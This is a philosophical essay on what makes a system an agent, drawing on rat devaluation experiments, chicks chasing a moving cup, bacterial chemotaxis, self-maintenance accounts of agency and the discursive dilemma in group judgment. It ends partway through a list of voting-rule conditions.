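Heyes and Dickinson wanted strict conditions for ascribing beliefs and desires because people ascribe them so readily. We are tempted to say that a sunflower wants the light, or that a mimosa folds its leaves because it fears being touched. They argue that realists about mental states won't be credible until they can specify when such explanations are unacceptable.

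The conditions do not require an animal to think about its reasons. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, points out that infants, dogs and rats fit their actions to their purposes without any sign of reflecting on why they should. Adults often do the same. Someone running for the last bus may not have considered whether they are trying to reach it before it leaves or to make the driver notice and wait.

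### Spoiling the food

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session.

The experimenters then made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, which gave them an aversion to it. For the experimental group this was the food they had earned by pressing, and for the control group it was the other food. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced anything. In both experiments, the experimental rats pressed less than the control rats.

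Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation. The control group matters because illness might make any rat sluggish or put it off food in general. Both groups had been ill and had come to dislike a food, and later tests confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong.

It also matters that no food arrived during the final test. If the lever had still delivered pellets, a rat with nothing but a habit would have pressed, tasted something revolting and become less likely to press again, without knowing what the lever was for. In the actual test, the rats had never experienced a press followed by a nasty pellet. They had learned in separate situations that pressing brought pellets and that the pellets were nasty, and they could press less only by somehow combining the two. The habit explanation predicts no difference between the groups, because the connection between the sight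 of the lever and the movement of pressing was as strong as ever.

Adams reported in 1982 that this result depends on how much training the rats have had. Rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing the lever pressed less once they associated the pellets with illness, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing for food they would no longer eat. The same lever press can therefore start as goal-directed and become habitual with more training.

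Dickinson has suggested that a well-trained rat presses so steadily that it hardly ever finds out what happens when it does not press, and so gradually loses track of the connection between pressing and food. If that is right, an overtrained rat may fail the devaluation test because it no longer meets the first condition, even though it knows that the pellets are nasty.

### The cup that ran away

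Experimenters can test the first condition more directly by changing what an action does. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put 40 hungry chicks one at a time in a straight alley with a food cup that moved in the same direction as the chick whenever it walked. For half the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did, so walking towards it drove it away. A chick 20 centimetres from the cup could reach it only by walking 20 centimetres in the opposite direction while the cup caught up from behind. For the control chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking towards it for twice the usual distance.

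Each half contained two groups of ten. In one group only the cup moved, and in the other the chick's whole visible surroundings moved with the cup. Every chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the food on each.

| What moved | Trials reaching the food: cup moved half as far | Trials reaching the food: cup moved twice as far |
|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 99% | 35% |
| The cup and the surroundings | 94% | 22% |

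The unsuccessful chicks were not slow or uninterested. Some of them ran after the cup so fast that they slipped and fell. When Hershberger turned off the tracking device and left the cup in one place, chicks from all four groups reached it on at least 96% of trials.

Like the thermostat with the rewired heater, these chicks kept doing what would normally bring them closer to the food, although this now moved them away from it. Heyes and Dickinson take this as evidence that a chick's approach to food is not caused by a belief that approaching will get it the food.

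Hershberger concluded instead that the chick intends to make the cup loom larger in its field of vision, and that its leg muscles work automatically to bring this about. He therefore credits the chick with a goal and denies only that it can choose the means. Similarly, a driver reversing a trailer for the first time usually turns the wheel the wrong way, even though she knows exactly where she wants the trailer to go. The experiment is strong evidence that the chicks did not know how to get the food, but much weaker evidence that they had no goal.

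One chick did learn to reach the food. It walked sideways with its head up, watching a piece of glitter tape on the wall above the cup instead of the cup itself, and lowered its head to eat when the tape was directly in front of it. It got the food on 54 of its last 60 trials. But if it lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup away just as the others did. Hershberger thinks it had learned a fixed routine that worked only while it ignored the cup.

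The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff offered another defence of the chicks. They suggested that approaching the cup, which ended in food on about 30% of trials, may have been rewarded often enough for the chicks to keep believing that it worked. Heyes and Dickinson replied with the example of a pigeon that had learned to peck at a spot of light because the light signalled food. The experimenters then withheld the food on every trial in which the pigeon pecked. Because food no longer followed the light, the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. Food then began to follow the light again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

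The pigeon started pecking again when it got food without pecking. If it had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, that food should have weakened the belief. This is convincing evidence that the pigeon was responding to what the light predicted, not to what its pecking did. It is less clear that the same explanation fits the chicks. When only the cup moved, they improved at first and then got worse, apparently because they had learned to walk to the right place but then began turning towards the cup too early.

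### Tasting the food again

A rat can have an aversion to a food and still work for it as hard as before if it has not yet discovered the aversion. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe earlier experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session and then became ill. When the rats could press again with no sugar available, only those that had tasted the sugar again since becoming ill pressed less.

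They propose that illness changes how the sugar will taste next time, but not the value the rat has stored for it. The stored value changes only after the rat tastes the sugar and finds it disgusting. Similarly, a person who was ill after eating oysters might look forward to the next plate until they tasted one.

The same is true of changes in hunger and thirst. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found that making rats less hungry reduced their lever pressing only if they had already eaten the pellets in that state.

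Robert Rescorla obtained results in the 1990s that seemed to contradict this. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then made them ill once after they had eaten one of the foods. They immediately did less of whichever action had earned that food, without having tasted it again.

Balleine and colleagues suspected that the difference depended on how close the action was to the food. In their earlier experiments, a rat had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the sugar, but Rescorla's rats had no panel to push. So they trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, and rewarded them with sugar solution. Straight after the sugar, eight rats received an injection that made them ill. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar.

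In the next day's test, without sugar, the first eight rats performed the second action less than the others but the first action just as often. In a follow-up experiment, all the rats became ill straight after the sugar, and half of them then tasted it again while the others drank water. Tasting the sugar again reduced the first action but did not affect the second.

The last step before the food seems to depend on a simpler process, in which cues that have accompanied the food lose their attraction as soon as illness spoils it. Earlier steps depend on a value that the rat learns by tasting the food. This makes devaluation harder to interpret. An experimenter who tests only the last step might mistake the simpler process for evidence of a goal. An experimenter who tests an earlier step without letting the rat taste the food again might miss a goal that the rat has.

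The finding also supports the idea that the rat represents its goal. The value that controls the earlier step can be out of date, so the rat can be wrong about how good the sugar would be. A state that merely reflected the rat's present bodily condition could not be wrong in this way.

### Damaged brains

Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau looked for the two kinds of control in the brain. In *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003), they compared healthy rats with rats that had damage to either the prelimbic or the infralimbic area, which are next to each other at the front of the brain. Healthy rats responded to devaluation after a little training but not after a lot. Rats with prelimbic damage ignored it even after a little training, while rats with infralimbic damage responded to it even after a lot.

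The two kinds of damage had opposite effects, so it is much more likely that different parts of the brain support the two kinds of control. If damage simply made rats slower or more confused, both groups should have become worse at adjusting. Behaviour alone would have been weaker evidence, since one mechanism might produce both patterns. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* describes an attempt to reproduce the effects of training and devaluation in a single simulated learner.

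Killcross and Coutureau's results also suggest that a habit overrides a rat's knowledge without erasing it. After extended training, healthy rats pressed the lever as if the food's value did not matter, but rats without a working infralimbic area still took it into account. Perhaps the healthy rats could still represent the food and its value but did not use that representation when they pressed, just as a system can contain a map without using it to plan.

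### Looking for habits in people

Turning people's goal-directed actions into habits in the laboratory has proved surprisingly difficult. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts. In one, 74 students responded to signals by pressing foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists. One group practised twice with each signal and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it would receive no more shocks. A student with a habit should have kept pressing the pedal that used to protect that wrist, but longer practice did not make this any more likely.

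Two of the other attempts repeated an experiment that Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues published in 2009. In the original, participants pressed keys to earn snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People who had trained for three days kept pressing keys for that snack more than people who had trained for one day. Neither attempt found this difference, nor did two later studies by other groups.

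The two later groups found that many of their participants kept working for the supposedly unwanted snack after only one day of training, and concluded that the task produces habits very quickly. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) suggests that these participants may still have wanted the snack. They knew that nobody would make them eat it straight away, so they may have been earning it for later.

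To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money instead of snacks. After training, one of the outcomes that had earned money began to cost money. Of the 107 students in the analysis, 55 had trained for one day and 52 for three. Most students adjusted their behaviour, and the amount of training made no difference. Those who did not adjust were more likely to have misunderstood the new rules. When the researchers reanalysed the data from the two snack studies, they found that habit-like behaviour there also depended on how well the devaluation had worked.

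In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) made the response prevent the reward instead of producing it. They too found no habits, even after three days of training.

Other methods have been more successful. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a mobile phone game in which longer training did make people less sensitive to devaluation. The keenest players were more likely to stay goal-directed, although they had practised more. Habits also appear in some experiments that force people to respond very quickly, and the same people choose correctly when they have more time. But *Does time pressure reveal habits* reports that two ways of testing people under time pressure gave different results, so it is not yet clear what such tests show.

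Most participants in these studies passed the devaluation test, so the results do not cast doubt on whether people have goals. They do show that failing the test is poor evidence of a habit unless we know that the outcome has lost its value. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, makes the general point that we can infer what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. Someone who keeps earning crisps after eating too many could be acting from habit or saving some for the train home. Experimenters can ask people which it is, and can at least offer a rat the food to see whether it eats it.

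### Whether the conditions are too strict

Allen and Bekoff thought that Heyes and Dickinson's conditions would exclude too many animals. They argued that no experiment can refute the claim that an animal has a particular belief, because we can always blame a failure on one of our other assumptions. They also complained that the proposed tests take no account of how animals evolved and how they live in the wild.

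Heyes and Dickinson accept that no single experiment is decisive, and say they always offered the conditions as practical guidance. In their own example of a misleading result, a rat that has become thirsty instead of hungry may keep working for sugar solution at the same rate simply because it has never tried the solution when thirsty. But they worry that if evolutionary considerations can excuse every failure, no result could count against explaining an animal's behaviour by its beliefs.

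Allen and Bekoff also point out that a mental state might affect behaviour without any reasoning about means and ends. A predator might have a mental image of its prey, for example, and a bee might have a map of its surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson agree that mental states can have effects that make no sense given what those states are about, such as the nervous climber's slip. But they ask how we could ever distinguish such effects from those of states that are not about anything. Useful behaviour isn't enough to show that a state is about something, because natural selection makes all sorts of mindless behaviour useful in the conditions where it evolved. So we have to see what the animal does when conditions are abnormal.

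This is a good argument for unusual experiments, but it does not show that they must involve rewards. If we carried a bee to a place it had never flown home from, and it flew straight to its hive, that would be some evidence of a map, whether or not we had changed the value of anything in the hive. The argument also concerns how we can find out about mental states, and an animal might have them even if nobody knows how to test it.

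Allen (1995), in *Intentionality*, thinks it is a mistake to define such states before doing the experiments. Early chemists did better to use colour and hardness as a rough guide to what was gold, and to revise that guide as they learned more. Defining gold by those properties would have prejudged whether everything that had them was the same substance. The two conditions have developed in much the same way. Once researchers discovered that rats may need to taste a food again, they changed how they tested whether the food's present value matters.

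An animal might also meet the conditions only some of the time. In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley argues that an animal can have reasons for acting in one context without being able to reason in general. A rat might know what its lever does but not what walking towards food does. The chicks' failure in the alley would then be evidence only about their approach to food.

### Is it still a behavioural test?

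Pressing a lever less often is behaviour, so a defender of the behavioural criterion can accept the devaluation experiments. The rat that had earned 100 pellets and the rat that had earned 500 behaved alike during training, but they were already disposed to behave differently if the pellets became nasty, and the strongest version of the criterion counts such dispositions. Anyone who explained the overtrained rat's pressing by a desire for food would wrongly predict that it would stop working for food it refused to eat. So neither the overtrained rats nor the chicks are examples of systems that pass the full behavioural test without representing a goal.

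So far, the two conditions only specify which dispositions matter. Kenton and colleagues had already required a system to adjust when the effects of its actions change. Heyes and Dickinson also require it to adjust when an outcome loses its value. The self-correcting thermostat meets the first requirement, because it can detect that "on" now cools the room, but it fails the second, because it cannot detect that 20 degrees is no longer worth having.

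However, Heyes and Dickinson require the adjustment to come from a belief and a desire, which goes beyond behaviour. A robot rat that worked from stored movements, like the robot dog, could press less after falling ill and tasting the pellets again, and could keep pressing despite the illness if it had already earned 500 rewards. No devaluation experiment could distinguish it from a real rat, but nothing inside it would represent a pellet or its value. If goal-directed action requires such a representation, then sensitivity to devaluation is only evidence that an action is goal-directed.

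The evidence that an animal represents outcomes becomes stronger as its options multiply. Suppose an animal knows 20 actions, each of which produces a different food, and any of the foods might go bad. If it represents outcomes, it needs to store 20 facts about what its actions produce and 20 values, and when a food spoils it only has to change one value. If it instead stored a separate instruction for each action and each combination of good and bad foods, it would need about 21 million instructions. A rat that adjusted correctly across all these combinations would almost certainly be representing the foods. The experiments with rats involve only one or two foods and actions, so simpler explanations are harder to rule out.

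A more direct test would be to alter a value inside the rat, as one might delete a bridge from a robot's map, and see whether the rat then avoided only the actions that led to sugar. Killcross and Coutureau's study is a step in this direction, but damaging a whole brain area shows only that the area matters, not what any particular state in it represents.

Even if goal-directed action requires represented goals, agency may not. A man who drives home by his usual route on the day he meant to stop at the shops is acting from habit, but he is still driving the car. Butterfill tentatively proposes that an event is an action if it happens because certain problems have been solved, such as which outcome to pursue and how to achieve it, whatever kind of mental state or process solved them. Butterfill warns that this definition is almost certainly incorrect. But it would cover habitual actions like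 the man's, and it would also count an overtrained rat's lever presses as actions. That seems right, since the rat is pressing the lever and the lever is not just moving under its paw.

A creature that had only habits would be a harder case. It would keep working for food it could no longer eat until enough bad experiences had weakened each habit separately. We could often predict its behaviour well by ascribing goals to it, but our predictions would fail whenever something it had worked for lost its value. This is a reason to consider it less of an agent than a rat that adjusts at once, but the reason depends only on what the creature would do. Only the case of the robot rat requires us to decide whether representing a goal matters in itself.

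## The swimming bacterium: must the goal be the system's own?

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and lives in the intestines of people and other animals. If one side of a dish has more sugar than the other, a population of these bacteria drifts towards that side. Biologists call this kind of movement chemotaxis.

The bacterium cannot steer. It swims with several long filaments, each with a rotary motor at its base. When the motors turn counter-clockwise, the cell moves in a roughly straight line, called a run. When they turn clockwise, it tumbles on the spot and ends up facing a roughly random direction. A run typically lasts about a second and covers 20 or 30 micrometres, at least ten times the cell's length, while a tumble lasts about a tenth of a second. The bacterium tumbles less often while the sugar concentration is rising, so its runs towards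 the sugar last longer than its runs away from it.

To climb a sugar gradient, the bacterium has to compare the concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago. When sugar reaches the receptors on its surface, the receptors weaken an internal signal that makes the motors turn clockwise. Enzymes then slowly attach chemical tags to the receptors, which brings the signal back to its usual strength. Because the number of tags lags behind the concentration, it serves as a short memory. If an experimenter suddenly adds sugar everywhere at once, the bacteria make longer runs for a while, although there is no gradient to climb.

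The tags represent the recent concentration in the same thin sense that the self-correcting thermostat's setting represents what its switch does. But nothing in the bacterium seems to represent reaching the sugar as a goal. In 1969, the biologist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot use as food and ignores others that it can. Similarly, an overtrained rat may work for food it won't eat.

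Many philosophers and biologists nevertheless count the bacterium as an agent. If they are right, agency does not require beliefs or desires, and something else must distinguish the bacterium from a thermostat. One proposal is that the bacterium's goal is its own, whereas people set the thermostat's target.

### Drawing a boundary

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), turn this proposal into a definition. They start from the loose idea that an agent does something by itself, in an environment, according to a goal or norm. From this they derive three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. They consider each condition necessary and the three together sufficient.

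Individuality means that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A living cell does this because reactions inside it build its membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemicals those reactions need. A gas in a container does not, because only the container keeps it together. Nor does a "workplace" of a table, a lamp and a computer, because these form a unit only for the person who uses them.

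We cannot tell from behaviour whether a system meets this condition, because we have to decide what the system is before we can record what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that we cannot always leave this decision to an observer. The observer is also an individual, and if being an individual always depended on a further observer, the regress would be infinite. This shows that some things must be individuals without anyone's help, but not that every agent must be, because the regress would stop at the first living observer, who could then draw a boundary around a robot.

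### Being the source of the movement

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of its activity. Rosenblueth and colleagues counted behaviour as active if the object itself supplied the energy. But a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and still controls where it goes. We might instead look for statistical signs that changes in the system come before changes in its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues object that someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it interact with gravity and the air in almost the same way, except for a split second at the start.

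They therefore require only that the system sometimes changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the system and E is the state of its environment. In the first two lines, each changes in a way that depends on both. Q is the set of conditions that govern this exchange, and p is some part of Q. In the last line, the system's own state changes p during a period T. For the diver, p includes contact with the ground. Her muscles end that contact, and gravity then pulls her down.

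This condition excludes a cell while sugar or water seeps through its membrane. It also excludes a kitten whose mother warms it, because the kitten benefits from the warmth but the mother is responsible for it.

As with the climber's hand, a film could not distinguish the dive from a slip, but the stronger behavioural criterion might. Asymmetry therefore adds less to that criterion than individuality does. It is also hard to apply because, as Barandiaran and colleagues admit, the person who builds the model often decides whether p is a condition of the exchange or just another variable in it. Kenton and colleagues' definition has the same problem with the distinction between mechanisms and ordinary variables.

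### Having something to lose

The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease comes from the person's own body but serves none of their goals. It meets the other two conditions but fails normativity. The definition applies to one kind of interaction at a time, so the same person can be an agent in walking but not in trembling. The definition therefore addresses both problems that Wong separated.

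A norm is something a system can fail to meet. The law of gravity is not a norm for planets, because they cannot fail to obey it. A thermostat can fail to keep a room at 20 degrees, but only by the standards of the people who use it. Even if we knew which goal best predicted a system's behaviour, we would not know whether that goal was the system's own or its designer's.

It is not obvious how a thing without a mind could have a norm of its own. Barandiaran and colleagues start from the fact that a living cell is always falling apart. Unlike a stone, which can last a million years without doing anything, a cell has to keep replacing its parts and finding energy. The philosopher Hans Jonas concluded in 1968 that continuing to exist is a goal for every living thing. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, traces the current version of this idea to a 2002 paper by Andreas Weber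 and Francisco Varela, and finds a problematic ambiguity in how its supporters define value and normativity.

In simplified form, the full definition says that a system is an agent in a given interaction with its environment if and only if:

1. it is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down by itself;
2. the network depends on conditions that its environment affects; and
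3. the system changes the interaction in ways that help to maintain some of these processes.

By this standard, sugar is good for *E. coli* whether or not anyone is watching, because without energy the network would stop. The standard does not depend on the bacterium's history either, so a bacterium that came together by chance would need sugar just as much.

The argument is weakest where it moves from what a cell needs to what it ought to do. A candle flame also keeps itself going. Its heat vaporises the wax, the burning vapour supplies more heat, and the rising air draws in oxygen. The flame will go out when the wax is gone, but hardly anyone would say that it ought to look for more. A defender of the definition can answer that a flame takes part in an exchange with its surroundings without changing the conditions of that exchange. But this answer relies on a distinction that still has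 no principled basis.

### Swimming with and without metabolism

Adler's results are a problem for this account because they suggest that *E. coli* itself might not qualify as an agent. The results persuaded most biologists that its swimming is independent of its metabolism, the chemistry by which it feeds and rebuilds itself. Metabolism makes the receptors and motors, but on this view they then work the same way whether the cell is starving or well fed. Barandiaran and colleagues say in a footnote that a part which follows a fixed norm, whatever the state of the whole, acts on the organism like an external constraint. The swimming mechanism of Adler's bacterium would then be something like a thermostat that the cell carries around. Yet the swimming usually helps to keep the cell alive, which is all the formal definition requires. Barandiaran and colleagues leave the status of such reflexes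 open, and the bacterium they list as a clear case of agency is one whose swimming depends on metabolism.

In *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) simulated bacteria whose metabolism directly controls their movement. Each bacterium contains a catalyst that helps turn an energy source and a raw material into more of itself. The catalyst also breaks down, so its level falls if the bacterium runs short of either ingredient. The more catalyst a bacterium has, the more likely it is to tumble. Well-fed bacteria therefore tumble more or less on the spot, and hungry ones wander at random until they reach food. The simulated bacteria have no receptors and no memory of past concentrations.

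Each run of the simulation started with 100 of these bacteria spaced evenly across a square. They gathered around a source of food, but not if another food was available everywhere. In another experiment, they gathered at two different foods in separate corners. The experimenters then added a chemical that made one of the foods unusable, and the bacteria left that corner but stayed in the other. They also moved away from a poison they could not detect, because it slowed their metabolism and so made them tumble less.

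Some real bacteria behave like this. In *Azospirillum brasilense*, blocking the use of one food ends only its attraction to that food. The evidence about *E. coli* is mixed. Adler reported that it ignores glycerol, which it can eat, but later researchers found that it swims towards glycerol at similar concentrations. Its attraction to oxygen also depends on metabolism. Egbert and colleagues suggest that it may have at least two mechanisms for chemotaxis.

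The experiment with the unusable food resembles outcome devaluation, except that the simulated bacteria do not anticipate anything. The rats pressed the lever less before any press had produced a nasty pellet. The bacteria leave a food only when their catalyst runs low, so they are responding to its current effect on them. Their behaviour depends on the food's value to them, although they do not represent that value.

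This arrangement can also cope with new situations. Egbert and colleagues imagine two chemicals that are poisonous separately but nourishing together. The simulated bacteria could respond correctly in both cases, whereas a bacterium that relied on receptors would need to evolve special machinery to do so. The model shows only that such a mechanism could work. Its designers chose the reaction rates by hand, and the bacteria never use up their food or spend energy on swimming.

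In a pond where every attractive chemical is also good food, both kinds of bacterium might gather in the same places. Blocking their digestion would reveal that they have different dispositions, but the definition requires more than dispositions to behave. A microscopic robot could copy all the movements of a bacterium from a stored list. It would leave a food that the bacterium could no longer use, even though it ran on a sealed battery and needed no food. The robot would have the bacterium's dispositions to move, but no network of processes that depends on finding sugar.

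### Burge's primitive agency

Tyler Burge's account of simple agents does not require a system to maintain itself. *Primitive agency and natural norms* (Burge 2009) presents a kind of agency that requires no representation, and Burge's 2010 book extends it to single-celled organisms such as paramecia and amoebae. The book describes primitive agency as "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism" that comes from the organism's central capacities for behaviour.

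Burge works mainly from examples. When a paramecium eats, it turns its whole body so that the opening of its gullet faces the food, and Burge counts this as an action. He doesn't count the movement of proteins through its membrane, because that involves only part of the organism. Shivering and sneezing belong to the whole organism and have useful functions, but he excludes them because they don't normally come from central capacities.

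Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, objects that Burge never explains what "central" means in a cell without a nervous system. In a paramecium, the obvious candidate is the nucleus. If the nucleus only has to regulate a process, nearly every process in the cell counts as action, because genes affect nearly all of them. If the nucleus must control the process directly, even swimming may not count, because in many single-celled swimmers it is largely controlled by machinery at the cell's surface. *E. coli* doesn't even have a nucleus. Pollon concludes that Burge's account is trivial, because it could fit any biological findings.

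That conclusion is too strong, because "central" might describe a function instead of a place. In *E. coli*, receptors for different chemicals all affect the same internal signal, which controls the motors. We could call this signal central because it combines many influences into one movement of the whole cell. Biologists could test this by exposing the cell to an attractive chemical and a harmful one together, to see whether its movement reflects both.

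Pollon's own account similarly identifies the most basic agency with moving towards the best overall place, given several competing needs. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* also treats agency as weighing several goals, and uses bacterial chemotaxis as an example.

Both Burge and Barandiaran's team drop the requirement of mental states and instead require the system to be organised in a certain way. On their accounts, it doesn't matter whether ascribing beliefs and desires to the bacterium improves our predictions. The bacterium must still act on its surroundings to be an agent, but behaviour alone is not enough.

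Other biologists and philosophers stay closer to the behavioural test. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, describes Denis Walsh's ecological account, on which a system has a purpose if it reaches its goal despite disturbances and changes course when necessary. A cheetah that turns whenever the gazelle turns meets this standard, and so does an amoeba hunting paramecia, although their mechanisms have little in common. Fulda argues that the goal explains why the cheetah turned left, and that the animal's organisation explains how a physical thing can have goals. On this combined view, we identify purposes by behaviour, but Fulda still denies that guided missiles and thermostats are agents, because their goals come from their design, which behaviour alone would not reveal.

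### Whether agency depends on a point of view

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of choices about how to describe it. They take the definition of agency by Barandiaran and colleagues, treat adaptation as a separate condition, and argue that each condition depends on such a choice.

Abel and colleagues' main example is a thermostat. We can draw its boundary in several places, much as we can treat a person's stick as part of the person or as part of the environment. Whether it is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables we include in our model. We can also find a goal for almost anything, as with Dennett's lectern. A broken thermostat that always gives a setting of 20 degrees might have the goal of doing that. A thermostat adapts if any change in its output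 counts as adaptation, but not if its rule has to change. Abel and colleagues conclude that whether the thermostat is an agent depends on choices they regard as arbitrary.

The 2009 definition provides the basis for a reply. We may be free to choose where a thermostat's boundary lies, but a bacterium produces its own. Some processes in the cell make its membrane, and they depend on other processes that in turn depend on the membrane. The sugar outside affects all of these processes, but they do not produce it. An observer who drew the boundary through the middle of the cell, or around the cell and half the pond, would miss this difference.

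The need to choose variables also doesn't make the choice arbitrary. We have to choose variables to describe a thermostat, but the candle under its metal strip showed that some choices fit what it does better than others. *Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) similarly distinguishes the variables an observer uses from those a system's own organisation produces. For example, *E. coli* turns down its genes for respiration when it gets warmer, before oxygen runs short. An observer can describe this response in many ways but did not create it. The bacteria can evolve to weaken it when researchers reverse the usual relation between warmth and oxygen.

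This reply still leaves some choices to make. Some organisms change their surroundings in ways they then depend on, as beavers do when they build dams, and Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether such surroundings are part of the agent. The presence of a self-made membrane also does not settle which changes count as changing the conditions of an interaction. Abel and colleagues are therefore right that the definition cannot yet be applied to every system without further decisions. But those decisions may matter very little in clear cases such as *E. coli*.

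### Goals that do not keep anyone alive

Survival explains little of why people write poems, support football teams or go on hunger strike. The problem arises in simpler animals too. A Pacific salmon stops eating, struggles up a river, spawns and dies. Its journey seems as clear a case of pursuing a goal as a bacterium's swim towards sugar, but the journey kills the salmon. Burge's account handles the salmon more easily, because it ties the function of behaviour to reproduction as well as survival.

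Barandiaran and colleagues reply that living things are only the clearest example of a self-maintaining network. Habits and social practices can maintain themselves too, and can have norms that do not concern survival. Someone who runs every morning stays fit enough to enjoy running and arranges her day around it, which makes her more likely to run tomorrow. A week in bed threatens this pattern, and she may feel that she ought to start running again. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces a path from the first self-maintaining cells to human autonomy.

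This covers many more human goals, but it makes it harder to say which goals are the person's own. Smoking also maintains itself, since each cigarette helps cause the craving for the next. The habit and the smoker's body have different norms, and the smoker may want to quit. Self-maintenance alone does not settle which of these is the smoker's own, so Frankfurt's question about the unwilling addict arises again.

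### Agents that are not alive

The definition does not mention life, which answers another common objection, that tying agency to life excludes machines by definition. Tomczyk makes this point in *I Act Therefore I Live?* and applies the conditions to groups of people and to combinations of people and machines. Barandiaran and Almendros have applied them to language models. The definition does exclude any machine that only pursues a target set by someone else.

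Under the definition, a machine's goals can be its own even if they come from someone else. If engineers built a robot that had to keep rebuilding its own parts from scrap metal, scrap would matter to its survival just as sugar matters to a bacterium's, even though the engineers had planned it that way. "Its own goal" can mean a goal that nobody gave the system or a goal on which the system's continued existence depends, and the definition requires only the latter. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger doesn't meet this requirement, because if it fails to reach the charger, it stops running but its parts remain intact, and someone can restart it a year later.

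Engineers have found it hard to build machines that produce and repair themselves. In 2003, Di Paolo suggested building robots with self-sustaining patterns of sensing and movement instead. Suppose a robot's internal connections strengthen with use and fade without it, and the robot has developed a pattern of circling a lamp. The pattern lasts only as long as the robot keeps circling, so it is precarious in roughly the way a cell is.

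Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, ask whether the free energy principle could describe such robots mathematically. The principle models a system as staying in the states it expects to be in by minimising free energy, roughly a measure of how badly its inputs fit its expectations. This also describes swinging pendulums, so they add that the system must choose its actions by their expected effect on its future free energy, as a simulated bacterium did in a 2020 study of chemotaxis. Miguel Aguilera and others object that the mathematics applies only when a system and its environment influence each other symmetrically, which would rule out interactional asymmetry. Kiverstein and colleagues think it is too early to give up, but they know of no one who has built the models they have in mind.

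The requirements for the robot with the lamp are easier to state. If someone moved the lamp or blocked the robot's path, the robot would have to change its movements in ways that kept the pattern going. Engineers would also have to look inside the robot to check that the pattern depended on being used, and that the robot was not just following a stored instruction to circle the lamp.

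## The voting committee: must the goals fit together?

Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, she is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and she behaved in a way that would breach it. The judges reach these views:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
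| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority on the premises only | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every judge applies the law correctly, yet different majorities find that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that she is not liable. Two judges find a contract and two find a breach, but only Judge 3 finds both.

In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), the political philosophers List and Pettit take this case from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma. It can arise whenever three or more people vote on connected questions.

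The court can avoid contradicting itself by voting only on the two premises and letting the law settle the conclusion, as in the last row of the table. It then finds the defendant liable, although two of its three members think she is not. Voting on the premises can even produce a result that every member opposes. List and Pettit imagine three employees who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worth making only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each claim has two supporters, so a vote on the premises commits the group to making it.

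Unlike a bacterium, a committee has no body of its own, and its members are already agents with their own goals. If the committee is also an agent, something has to turn the members' separate opinions into a set of beliefs and goals that one agent could act on.

### Why no voting rule will do

Majority voting might simply be a bad rule, so List and Pettit ask whether any rule could do better. They assume that each member's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed. In other words, the member accepts either each claim or its negation, never accepts both, and accepts whatever follows from the other claims she accepts. A good rule should give the group judgments with the same three properties. List and Pettit also want the rule to meet three conditions:

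1. Universal domain: it works for every combination of rational judgments the members might hold.
2. Anonymity: it makes no difference which members hold which judgments.
3. Systematicity: the group's judgment on a claim depends only on the members' judgments on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

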